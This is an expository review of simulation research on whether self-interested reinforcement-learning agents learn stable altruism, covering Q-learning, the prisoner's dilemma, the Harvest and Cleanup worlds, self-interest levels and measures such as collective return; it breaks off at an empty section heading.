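# Simulation evidence on stable altruism among learning agents in different environments

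## What altruism, convergence and stability mean among learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in the same simulated world. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which the simulation's rules compute from what happened. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used such simulations to study how self-interested individuals come to help one another, a question biologists and economists had long been asking.

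Suppose ten agents share a field where food grows back more slowly the more they eat. An agent that leaves part of each meal goes hungrier, but the others find more to eat. If every agent is trained only on its own intake, do any of them end up leaving food, and under what conditions? Do they still leave it after another million training steps, or after the researcher adds an agent that eats everything? Zamora, Millán and Murciano (1998) claimed in *Learning and stabilization of altruistic behaviors in multi-agent systems by reciprocity* that agents rewarded only for individual performance can learn stable altruism, even in changing environments. The strength of that claim depends on what "altruism" and "stable" mean.

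### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each situation, or state, it gives a probability to every available action. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that it brings in more reward over time. The usual target, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, set out among the basics of the field, is the expected value of a discounted sum:

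r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. With γ = 0.99 it counts as about 0.90, and with γ = 0 it counts for nothing. γ matters a great deal for altruism because an agent that helps gives up reward now and gets any benefit later.

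Q-learning is a simple and common way of learning a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each step, which brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, it shifts the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. Without exploration, an agent can get stuck on the first action that worked.

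Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values for a single agent in a world with finitely many states and actions, under certain conditions on α. The proof doesn't apply to several agents learning independently. The standard model for that case is the Markov game, in which the agents' combined actions determine the next state and each agent has its own reward function. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, and they are learning too. Suppose agent A learns that helping B increases its own reward, because B returns the favour. A thousand steps later, B learns that it can take the help and give nothing. A's estimates are now wrong, although the rules of the world haven't changed. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and they add that agents have trouble telling a teammate's exploration from random noise in the environment. Similar confusion can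 cause problems where help depends on trust, because a partner that tries out selfishness in one move out of twenty may look, for a while, like one that is turning selfish.

### Two games in which helping costs something

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest world in which the problem appears. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to the agent choosing the row are:

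| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defection is the best reply whatever the other agent does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, and this advantage is largest when the other agent is certain to cooperate. Two agents that both reason or learn this way get 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

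A self-interested learner, meaning one trained only on its own reward from the environment, therefore has every reason to defect here, even though defection leaves the group worse off. This conflict makes the game a social dilemma. Du and colleagues give the general conditions for two players. Mutual cooperation must earn each agent more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (3 against an average of 2.5 in this table). There must also be an incentive to defect, which can come from greed, fear or both. Greed means that an agent earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it, and fear means that an agent earns more by defecting against a defector than by being exploited by it. The payoffs above create both incentives.

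In the donation game, an agent can bear a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. If c = 1 and b = 3, each agent gets 2 when both give and 0 when neither does. If only one gives, the giver gets −1 and the other gets 3. Withholding leaves an agent better off by c whatever the other does. This makes the effect of helping easier to calculate than in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

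### Acts, repayment and preferences

An altruistic act lowers the actor's immediate reward and raises another agent's reward. Every gift in the donation game is altruistic, and so is every cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. The definition concerns a single moment, so a researcher can use the game's rules to identify an altruistic act without knowing why the agent acted or what happened afterwards.

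The same act can benefit the actor over a longer period. If two agents take turns giving, the first gives up 1 now and receives 3 at the next step. This is repaid altruism, because the actor later recovers what it gave up. With a discount factor of γ, the exchange is worth −1 + 3γ to the learner, which is positive only if γ is above 1/3 (in general, above c/b). An agent with γ = 0.2 will tend to unlearn giving, even though its undiscounted rewards from the exchange add up to 2. Because "repaid" can refer to either total reward or the discounted reward that the agent is trained to maximise, a careful write-up states which one it uses.

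Altruism is unrepaid when it leaves the actor worse off, over its whole life or training run, than if it had not helped. An agent can earn less than its neighbours without meeting this definition. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a review of the terminology of social evolution, gives an example with two individuals. A cooperator invests x, the investment yields 3x, and the pair split the yield equally. If the other individual is a defector, the cooperator gains x/2 and the defector gains 3x/2. The cooperator would have gained nothing by holding back, so cooperating was in its own interest. Some evolutionary theorists call such behaviour weak altruism. An experimenter who only ranks agents by score within their group would mistake it for a sacrifice.

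In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, Montanier and Bredeche simulate robots that harvest food, and they reserve "altruism" for sacrifices that permanently reduce the actor's fitness. But they measure it at each meal, as the energy a robot could have taken minus the energy it took. If a robot has room for all 50 units in a food item but eats only 10, it has given up 40 units. This is a good measure of a single altruistic act, but it doesn't by itself establish a permanent loss, because a food item grows back sooner when a robot leaves part of it, and the same robot may be the next to eat there.

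An altruistic preference, by contrast, is part of an agent's reward function rather than a property of any action. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) expresses it as a level λ, which is 0 for an agent that ignores others' welfare, 1 for one that values its own and others' welfare equally, and negative for a hostile one. With two agents, λ times the partner's reward is added to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better once λ exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1 + λ, so λ only has to exceed 1/4. An agent with λ = 0.8 will therefore keep cooperating with a permanent defector even though it gets 0 from the environment every round, because its training reward is 4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting.

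That agent's altruism is unrepaid and will probably persist, but it would be odd to call it a discovery, since the designer wrote it into the reward. Conversely, agents with λ = 0 may repeatedly perform altruistic acts because those acts increase their own reward. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from behaviour alone, so any claim that altruism "emerged" needs to include the reward function.

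### Whether repaid help deserves the name

Biologists have argued for decades about what counts as altruism. In the biological definition, altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises the recipient's. West and colleagues insist on measuring both effects in lifetime direct fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual itself produces. By that standard, they write, "reciprocal altruism is not altruistic". An individual that refuses to help now won't receive help later, so helping benefits it overall, and the behaviour should be classed as mutual benefit. They trace the confusion to Robert Trivers, who introduced reciprocal altruism in 1971 with a definition that required only an apparent detriment to the actor. They reply that such behaviour could not spread by natural selection unless the detriment is short-term and some later benefit outweighs it. William Hamilton,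 whose classification of social behaviour they follow, also thought reciprocal altruism was misnamed.

Other fields have changed the terminology in different ways. According to *Morals Matter in Economic Games*, behavioural economists and evolutionary biologists continued Trivers's idea under the name "direct reciprocity", and its connotation shifted from altruism to cooperation. In machine learning, "altruism" has taken on a looser meaning. Du and colleagues explain that the field calls an agent altruistic if it gives weight to how others fare, whether or not helping costs it anything. Their example is a reward that combines an agent's own payoff with a share of the group's. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, 2021) treats an agent as altruistic when it acts to increase the number of states another agent can reach, and it doesn't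 require a cost to the helper either. Both usages are broader than the strict biological one, which excludes repaid help because its cost doesn't last.

There is a decent practical case for using "altruism" broadly. An observer sees the momentary cost first and has to investigate whether it is later recovered. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes the related point that whether a momentarily costly cooperative behaviour counts as mutualistic or truly costly depends on its explanation, which is what the researcher is trying to find. That work reserves "altruism" for a willingness to give up payoffs for another's benefit, which is close to the altruistic preference above. The older term "reciprocal altruism" is also entrenched, and even West and colleagues don't expect anyone to stop using it.

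On substance, however, the strict side has the stronger argument, and its reasoning applies to learning agents. A self-interested learner that works properly maximises its own long-run reward, so it should learn repaid altruism, if the environment offers it and γ is high enough, and unlearn unrepaid altruism. If unrepaid altruism persists among agents trained purely on their own reward, the first explanations to check are that training stopped too early or that the agents explored too little to discover that withholding help increases their reward. The 1998 claim by Zamora and colleagues concerns repaid altruism, since it is conditional on future benefits that exceed the current loss. A reader who took it for a claim about self-sacrifice would badly overrate it. The adjectives "repaid" and "unrepaid" prevent this mistake while keeping the familiar noun.

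### Convergence and the four tests of stability

Convergence is the point at which further training no longer noticeably changes the agents' behaviour. Researchers usually recognise it by a flat learning curve. However, many training schedules lower the learning rate and the amount of exploration towards zero, and this alone can flatten the curve, whatever behaviour the agents have reached.

Altruism is stable under a specified test if it persists through that test. The four tests that matter here are further learning, the arrival of a selfish newcomer, unfamiliar partners, and a changed environment. A group can converge and still fail all four tests.

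Suppose training has brought ten agents to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researcher has switched exploration off. Each agent plays ten rounds with each of the nine others and earns a reward of 3 per round, or 270 in all. The agents might all be cooperating unconditionally, or they might all be playing tit for tat, cooperating in the first round with each partner and then copying that partner's previous move. As long as everyone cooperates, both strategies produce the same moves and rewards.

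Now replace one agent with a newcomer that always defects:

| | Newcomer's total | Total of each original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 450 | 240 |
| Tit-for-tat players | 126 | 249 |

Among unconditional cooperators, the newcomer earns 5 in every round and ends up with nearly twice what the others earn. If the others copy the most successful agent or start learning again, cooperation declines until everyone defects and earns 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) describes the evolutionary version, which Richard Dawkins named "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists out-reproduces them, and its descendants eventually take over. Among tit-for-tat players, the newcomer exploits each partner once and then earns 1 a round, so it ends up with far less than they do.

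The unconditional group can fail even without a newcomer. If exploration is switched back on, one of its own members will eventually try defecting and learn that it gets 5 instead of 3. In the tit-for-tat group, a player who defects once gets 5 and then, when the partner retaliates, 0, instead of 3 in both rounds. Defecting is better only if γ is below 2/3. So the tit-for-tat group can survive further learning if its members are patient enough and can't tell which round is the last.

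An agent that passes these two tests may still fail the others. Unfamiliar partners are agents never met in training, and Du and colleagues say that an agent has to reciprocate with those willing to cooperate while resisting those out to exploit it. If a tit-for-tat player meets a partner that follows the same rule but opens with a defection, the two take turns exploiting each other for as long as they play. They average 2.5 a round, instead of the 3 that the tit-for-tat player would have earned with a copy of itself. A changed environment can also undermine cooperation, for example when each encounter is shortened from ten rounds to one. Tit-for-tat players will keep cooperating at first, but there is no second round in which to return the favour or punish a defection. Once they resume learning, they are back in the single-round game, where defection is the best reply.

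## Choosing an environment and checking that helping is costly there

A matrix game is defined by a payoff table, which shows at a glance whether cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff. Cooperation in such a game is a single move, and all its effects arrive in the same round. Many simulations instead use Markov games, where no single action amounts to cooperation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the agents had eight to ten actions each, all of them steps, turns or shots with a beam. Whether such an agent cooperates depends on the sequence of hundreds of actions it takes.

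This is closer to what helping involves outside a payoff table, but it makes experiments harder. Agents can cooperate to any degree, the benefit of helping can come hundreds of steps after the helper's loss, and an agent may fail to help only because it never learned how. The rules also don't specify how much reward an agent loses by helping, so the experimenter has to measure that loss before claiming that any agent made a sacrifice.

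### Harvest and Cleanup

Two worlds turn up again and again in this research. In Harvest, agents must hold back from a resource that regrows by itself (a commons dilemma). In Cleanup, they must do unrewarded work to make the resource grow at all (a public goods dilemma). Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, who used both worlds to evolve altruistic motives, specify them as follows:

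| | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 5 |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Map | 38 × 16 | 25 × 18 |
| Field of view | 15 × 15, centred on the agent | 15 × 15, centred on the agent |
| Eating an apple | +1 | +1 |
| Tagging another agent | −1 for the tagger, −50 for the target | −1 for the tagger, −50 for the target |
| Helping | leaving apples uneaten | cleaning the river |

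The window covers at most half of the Cleanup map and less of the Harvest map, so an agent often can't see what the others are doing. Tagging lets agents punish free-riders, but each hit removes 51 points from the group's total.

In Harvest, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. In the version Hughes and colleagues describe, this probability is 0.05 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and 0 with none. A picked apple therefore takes about 20 steps on average to regrow in a dense patch, but about 200 where only one neighbour is left. Once agents have eaten every apple in an area, it stays bare until the episode ends.

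Suppose an agent passes up an apple, and this lets k more apples grow later. The agent loses one apple now and, if all five agents are equally likely to pick the later apples, gets back k/5 on average. It therefore gains from restraint only if k is above 5, even before discounting. The group gains if k is above 1, so when k is between 1 and 5, restraint is good for the group and bad for the agent. Whatever the value of k, a neighbour may eat the spared apple one step later.

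In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river runs through a different part of the map. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the water, at which point no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river in that state, so nobody eats until somebody has cleaned. Cleaning earns nothing, and whoever does it is away from the field while others eat. (Anyone rebuilding Cleanup from the 2018 paper should know that its supplement gives the growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste. Taken literally, apples would grow fastest beside the dirtiest river, which contradicts the main text.)

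Altruistic acts are easier to count in Cleanup than in Harvest, because cleaning is a separate action. In Harvest, an agent that walks past an apple may be showing restraint or heading for a denser patch.

Versions of the same world also differ in important ways. Harvest descends from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Up to twelve agents played that game, and an agent that was hit lost no points but was removed from the game for 25 steps. This removal rule produces quite different behaviour, as the last part of this section describes.

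### Testing for a dilemma

In two-player worlds such as Gathering and Wolfpack, researchers could estimate a payoff table by pairing trained policies with one another. With five players, the table would have five dimensions and be unwieldy, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram instead. It plots an agent's average return against the number of other agents that cooperate, with one curve for an agent that cooperates and another for one that defects.

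In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each curve has two points. The vertical gap between the curves is the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, which is 1 if the other agent defects and 2 if it cooperates.

Their test keeps the earlier two-player conditions, except the comparison with an even chance of exploiting and being exploited. In a larger group, fear means that defecting beats cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does when many others cooperate.

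Drawing the curves requires agents that reliably cooperate and agents that reliably defect, which Hughes and colleagues produced by altering the environments. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced them to cooperate. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They write that the diagrams prove both environments are social dilemmas, but the diagrams show this only for those policies, and a smarter selfish policy might shift the curves.

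In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) drew their diagrams without changing the environments' rules. They took policies that had learned to be selfish or cooperative under different rewards, mixed them in every proportion, and averaged the returns over 225 episodes per mixture. This takes more work, but it measures how much reward agents give up when they cooperate in the way they actually learned to.

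They also set a stricter condition, from a theoretical paper by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023): whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, the group's total payoff must rise. Hughes and colleagues don't require this. The difference matters in a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, where the players earn 6 in total if all three cooperate, 7 if one defects, 5 if two defect and 0 if all do. The game passes the 2018 test, because a lone defector gets 4 where cooperating would have earned it 2. But if that player cooperates too, the total falls from 7 to 6, so its sacrifice leaves the group worse off. The stricter condition seems better for studying altruism, since it guarantees that the others gain more than the helper gives up.

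### The self-interest level

A Schelling diagram establishes that cooperation is costly. The self-interest level indicates how large the conflict is between the agent and the group. Willis and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for matrix games. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

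A social dilemma is resolved when cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep with the dilemma still resolved. The lower s* is, the more they must share to resolve the dilemma, and the stronger the temptation to be selfish.

For the prisoner's dilemma used so far, sharing turns the row player's payoffs into these:

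| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| Defect | 5s | 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5s and cooperating yields 3, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.6. The definition also requires cooperation to be better against a defector, where cooperating yields 5(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so s must be below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the level is 0.6, the point at which an agent facing a cooperator is indifferent. This agrees with the altruistic preference λ worked out earlier for the same game, because an agent that keeps 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.4 of its partner's values the partner's reward at 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, of its own.

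Willis and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. Its level is 3/4, which means agents must give away 25% of their rewards. With a temptation payoff of 5, they must give away 40%.

The level also depends on the size of the group. With n agents it cannot fall below 1/n, because there every agent receives an equal share of the total and has the same interest as the group. In the 2023 paper's three-player version of the game, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the others 3 in total by cooperating, and the level drops to 3/5. Extending the calculation to n players gives 3/(n + 2), which is 1/3 for seven. A level of 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible between two agents, but among seven it would indicate a milder conflict than this game's.

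Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't change the self-interest level. Cooperating in the last round can't affect later rounds, so it has to benefit the agent within that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate while keeping all of their rewards, because each expects the other to reciprocate. The self-interest level excludes this effect and measures how much sharing would make cooperation in each agent's interest without any expectation of reciprocity.

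### Measured levels in three worlds

Nobody can calculate the level of a world like Harvest by hand, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They used three worlds from Melting Pot, a suite built to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Two of these, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-player versions of the worlds described above. In the third, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. Episodes lasted 2,000 steps.

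The researchers began training with a single agent and added the others one at a time, with each agent learning only from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven ate everything and collapsed. In a bigger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does. The researchers then introduced sharing and lowered s step by step, training for 9,000 episodes at each value. They chose to start from selfish agents because, if even those agents switch to cooperating at some value of s, learning is more likely to lead to cooperation from any starting point.

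As the estimate of s*, they took the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they had measured:

| World | Agents | Estimated level | Weight on each other agent's reward, relative to one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none: not a dilemma | none |

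The last column converts the levels with the formula above. The change in Commons Harvest was abrupt. The group averaged 295 apples when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up the change was more gradual, with averages of 3,646 at 33%, 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%.

The Commons Harvest estimate looks reasonably solid. The Clean Up estimate is shakier because it depends on the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. They rejected 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, using a threshold of 0.1. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, they would have accepted 0.29, and Clean Up would have had the same estimated range as Commons Harvest. With only five training runs per setting, it would be unwise to claim that one environment is harder than the other.

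Both figures depend on the learning algorithm. Even the best group of seven in Commons Harvest collected less than a single agent did alone, so "fully cooperative" here means the best result these learners achieved. The figures may not hold for the five-player, 1,000-step versions, which need a new measurement.

### When cooperation turns out to pay

Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for Externality Mushrooms and found that an agent was generally better off cooperating, although the rewards make helping look costly. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones, which serves as punishment. The diagram also showed that the group did best with one defector. More sharing didn't raise the group's total reward, and performance fell slightly.

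The reason is that eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour appear. An agent that eats green instead of red gets 0.4 instead of 1, a loss of 0.6, but it then receives 0.4 every time another agent eats one of the extra green mushrooms. If discounting is ignored, two of these rewards more than make up for the loss, so choosing green is altruism that also benefits the agent.

Agents trained in the normal way, all together from the start, ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and received little reward, although each would have done better by eating green ones. They had not learned this because the reward for eating green comes many steps later, and adding players gradually was enough to teach them. A researcher who mistook their behavior for the selfish outcome of a dilemma might introduce a new mechanism, see the agents switch to green, and claim that altruism had emerged. But the mechanism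 would have fixed a learning problem, and no agent would have made a lasting sacrifice.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about a similar world. Its suite contains nine worlds, including versions of Harvest, Clean Up and Mushrooms, and trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's standard setup. The paper reports that Schelling diagrams confirm these worlds are social dilemmas. The two results needn't contradict each other, because SocialJax uses its own map layouts and the looser 2018 conditions, and a diagram always depends on the policies chosen for it. But a researcher who wants to claim altruism in Mushrooms should draw the diagram for the exact version used and apply the stricter condition.

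Commons Harvest and Clean Up passed that stricter test, so it is at least possible to claim altruism in them. In Commons Harvest, defecting earned more reward than cooperating, however many others cooperated. In Clean Up, selfish agents clean too, because cleaning a river that nobody else will clean can be in an agent's own interest. In one recording, three agents trained purely on their own rewards cleaned at the start of the episode, left once apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. Seeing an agent clean is therefore not evidence of a sacrifice. Cooperative policies differed from selfish ones in that they typically began cleaning at a lower level of pollution.

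### What to record

Collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode, is the figure that most papers lead with. It has to be there, because without it nobody can tell whether helping did the group any good. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If Rᵢ is agent i's return, then

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n × sum of all Rᵢ)

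Suppose five agents earn 400 between them in Cleanup. If they take turns cleaning and earn 80 each, equality is 1. If one agent cleans throughout and earns nothing while the others earn 100 each, it is 0.8. If one agent gets all 400, it is 0.2. A group can therefore score fairly high even when one member does all the cleaning for nothing, and the score doesn't identify that member. Fines can also push individual returns below zero, where the formula no longer makes sense. When tagging is common, it is safer to calculate equality from apples eaten and report fines separately.

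Sustainability is the average step at which agents receive positive rewards. In a 1,000-step episode of Harvest, steady picking gives a score of about 500, while a group that picks all the apples in the first 100 steps scores below 100. Wang and colleagues didn't plot sustainability for Cleanup, where they don't consider it meaningful.

A claim of altruism depends on the cost to each helper, which none of these measures captures. Counting each agent's helpful acts is a first step toward measuring that cost. Hughes and colleagues count the waste cells that each player cleans but report the sum. Studies should keep the individual counts, because in Hughes and colleagues' most successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

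Counting acts doesn't measure how much reward an agent gives up by helping. To measure this, the experimenter can take the trained group, replace one helper with a defector, keep the other agents' policies fixed and rerun the same episodes. If the defector earns 120 where the helper earned 70, the helper gave up 50. This difference is the gap in the Schelling diagram, measured for one agent. It includes the effect of any tagging that the defection provokes, but not of what the others would learn to do if training continued.

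Where agents share rewards, the experimenter should report how much reward a helper gives up both before and after sharing. In Clean Up, one of the agents that Willis and colleagues trained with sharing became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Before sharing is counted, it gave up all its apple reward, but at s = 0.25 each of the six other agents would pass it an eighth of the reward from every apple they picked, and its training reward included that share.

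### High returns without altruism

The commons game of Perolat and colleagues shows most clearly the risk of relying on collective return. Each agent learned only from its own rewards. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they had become good at harvesting and began to strip the map early in each episode. Their total harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. It began to recover around episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its starting level, and sustainability also rose.

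The agents produced this pattern by learning to shoot one another, though on a plot of those two measures it looks like a selfish group learning restraint. Each hit took a rival out of the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. The researchers caught this because they also recorded the average number of agents not serving a time-out, which they call peace, and it fell steadily as the total rose. When they disabled shooting, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable.

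In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of part of the map, harvested there sustainably, and earned more than they did. It lost nothing by holding back, because only it would pick the apples it left.

Collective return can also mislead in the other direction. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models control the agents in extended versions of both worlds. In a mixed group of five, one cooperative agent lowered its own return by keeping the river clean enough for apples to grow. In the Harvest version, one cooperative agent held back but could not stop the others from eating everything, so the group's total return alone would not have revealed its restraint.

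## Setting a baseline: what self-interested learners do in repeated games

Agents may begin to cooperate when a researcher gives them reputations or lets them punish one another. To credit the new mechanism, the researcher has to know what the same agents would have done without it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the easiest setting in which to establish this baseline. Its payoff table specifies what a player gives up with each cooperative move, and theory predicts which forms of cooperation purely selfish players can sustain. But whether learning agents ever find those forms depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the agents.

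### When selfish players can keep cooperating

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent defection by both players is always an equilibrium. Another can be for both to play tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous move.

A tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on what its partner did last, so an agent facing one has just three plans worth comparing. Their discounted totals are:

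- always cooperating: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
- alternating between defecting and cooperating: 5 + 0γ + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ²)
- always defecting: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Against tit for tat, cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when γ is at least 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation only when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means γ ≥ 2/3, and at those values two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. The best reply to tit for tat is to alternate when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect every time when γ is below 1/4.

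The discount factor γ can also stand for the probability that the two players will meet again after each round. If γ is 2/3, encounters last three rounds on average. *Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Is Learned by Operant Conditioning Mechanisms* (Gutnisky and Zanutto, 2004) reports that Axelrod and Hamilton found a similar threshold in simulations of evolving strategies, where tit for tat succeeded only if partners were likely enough to meet again.

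This equilibrium can break down when a partner defects by accident. If the injured player retaliates, as tit for tat requires, the two players take turns exploiting each other, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²) to the injured player. Forgiving is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more whenever γ is above 2/3. In that case, a learner that works out the best move for every situation will stop playing tit for tat, even against a partner that plays it.

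Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list the policies that a Q-learner can settle on if it remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself. Besides permanent defection, there are only two. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, whichever move it was. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and before allowing for exploration, the conditions are these:

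| Policy | Discount factor needed | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any | no change |
| Grim trigger | at least 1/2 | both defect from then on |
| Pavlov | above 1, so never | both defect once, then cooperate again |
| Tit for tat | at least 2/3, but learners don't settle on it | the players take turns exploiting each other |

Pavlov fails here because its punishment is too light. A player that defects against it gets 5 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3, so any player that discounts the future gains by defecting. In general, Pavlov can sustain cooperation only if γ exceeds the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator (here 5 − 3) divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (here 3 − 1). This temptation ratio is 1 in the table used so far, which makes the game a harsh dilemma.

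That leaves grim trigger, which rarely sustains cooperation when agents explore. If each agent makes the opposite of its preferred move in 1% of rounds, a cooperating pair playing grim trigger switches to defection after about 50 rounds on average. The pair resumes cooperating only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes 10,000 rounds on average. Over a long run, both cooperate in about 0.5% of rounds. With these payoffs and one round of memory, even very patient selfish learners should end up defecting almost all the time.

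### Three rounds by hand

Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has experienced. The simplest learner has no memory at all. It is always in the same state, so it keeps only two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. Its present move can't change its next state, and in the long run the future adds the same amount to both estimates. Setting γ to 0 therefore makes the arithmetic easier without changing which action wins. Let α be 1/2, and let agents A and B both start with estimates of 2 for each action:

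| Round | A | B | A's Q(C), Q(D) | B's Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 1, 2 | 2, 3.5 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates (exploring) | 1, 3.5 | 1, 3.5 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 2.25 | 1, 2.25 |

In round 1, A gets 0 for cooperating, so its Q(C) moves halfway to 0, from 2 to 1. B gets 5 for defecting, so its Q(D) moves halfway to 5, from 2 to 3.5. By round 3, each has exploited the other once and prefers to defect. From then on, Q(D) falls towards 1 but never below it, and any agent that tries cooperating gets 0 and lowers its Q(C) further, so both continue to prefer defection.

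Now suppose that both happen to cooperate in round 1. Each gets 3, so Q(C) rises to 2.5 while Q(D) stays at 2. Both therefore cooperate again, and Q(C) rises to 2.75 after round 2 and 2.875 after round 3. Without exploration they will cooperate forever, because neither will find out that defecting would give it 5.

A single exploratory move can end this cooperation. If A defects in round 4, its Q(D) jumps to 3.5, while B's Q(C) falls to about 1.4, and both agents now rank defection first. In round 5 they both defect, A's Q(D) falls to 2.25, and A ranks cooperation first again. B still ranks defection first, so A cooperates alone in round 6, gets 0, and goes back to defecting. If both had returned to cooperation in the same round, it would have started again. Chance movements in the estimates can therefore end cooperation or restore it.

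Bertrand and colleagues summarise what theorists have proved about memoryless learners of this type, using a model that averages out the randomness. There is always an equilibrium in which agents estimate a higher value for defecting than for cooperating, and never one in which they estimate a higher value for cooperating. For some payoffs and exploration rates, another equilibrium exists where the two estimates are equal and agents cooperate part of the time. Agents without memory can't react to what their partners did, so they aren't cooperating to return a favour or deter a defection. Their cooperation would look altruistic to an observer, but they cooperate only because they haven't learned what defecting earns.

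### Early experiments with learners

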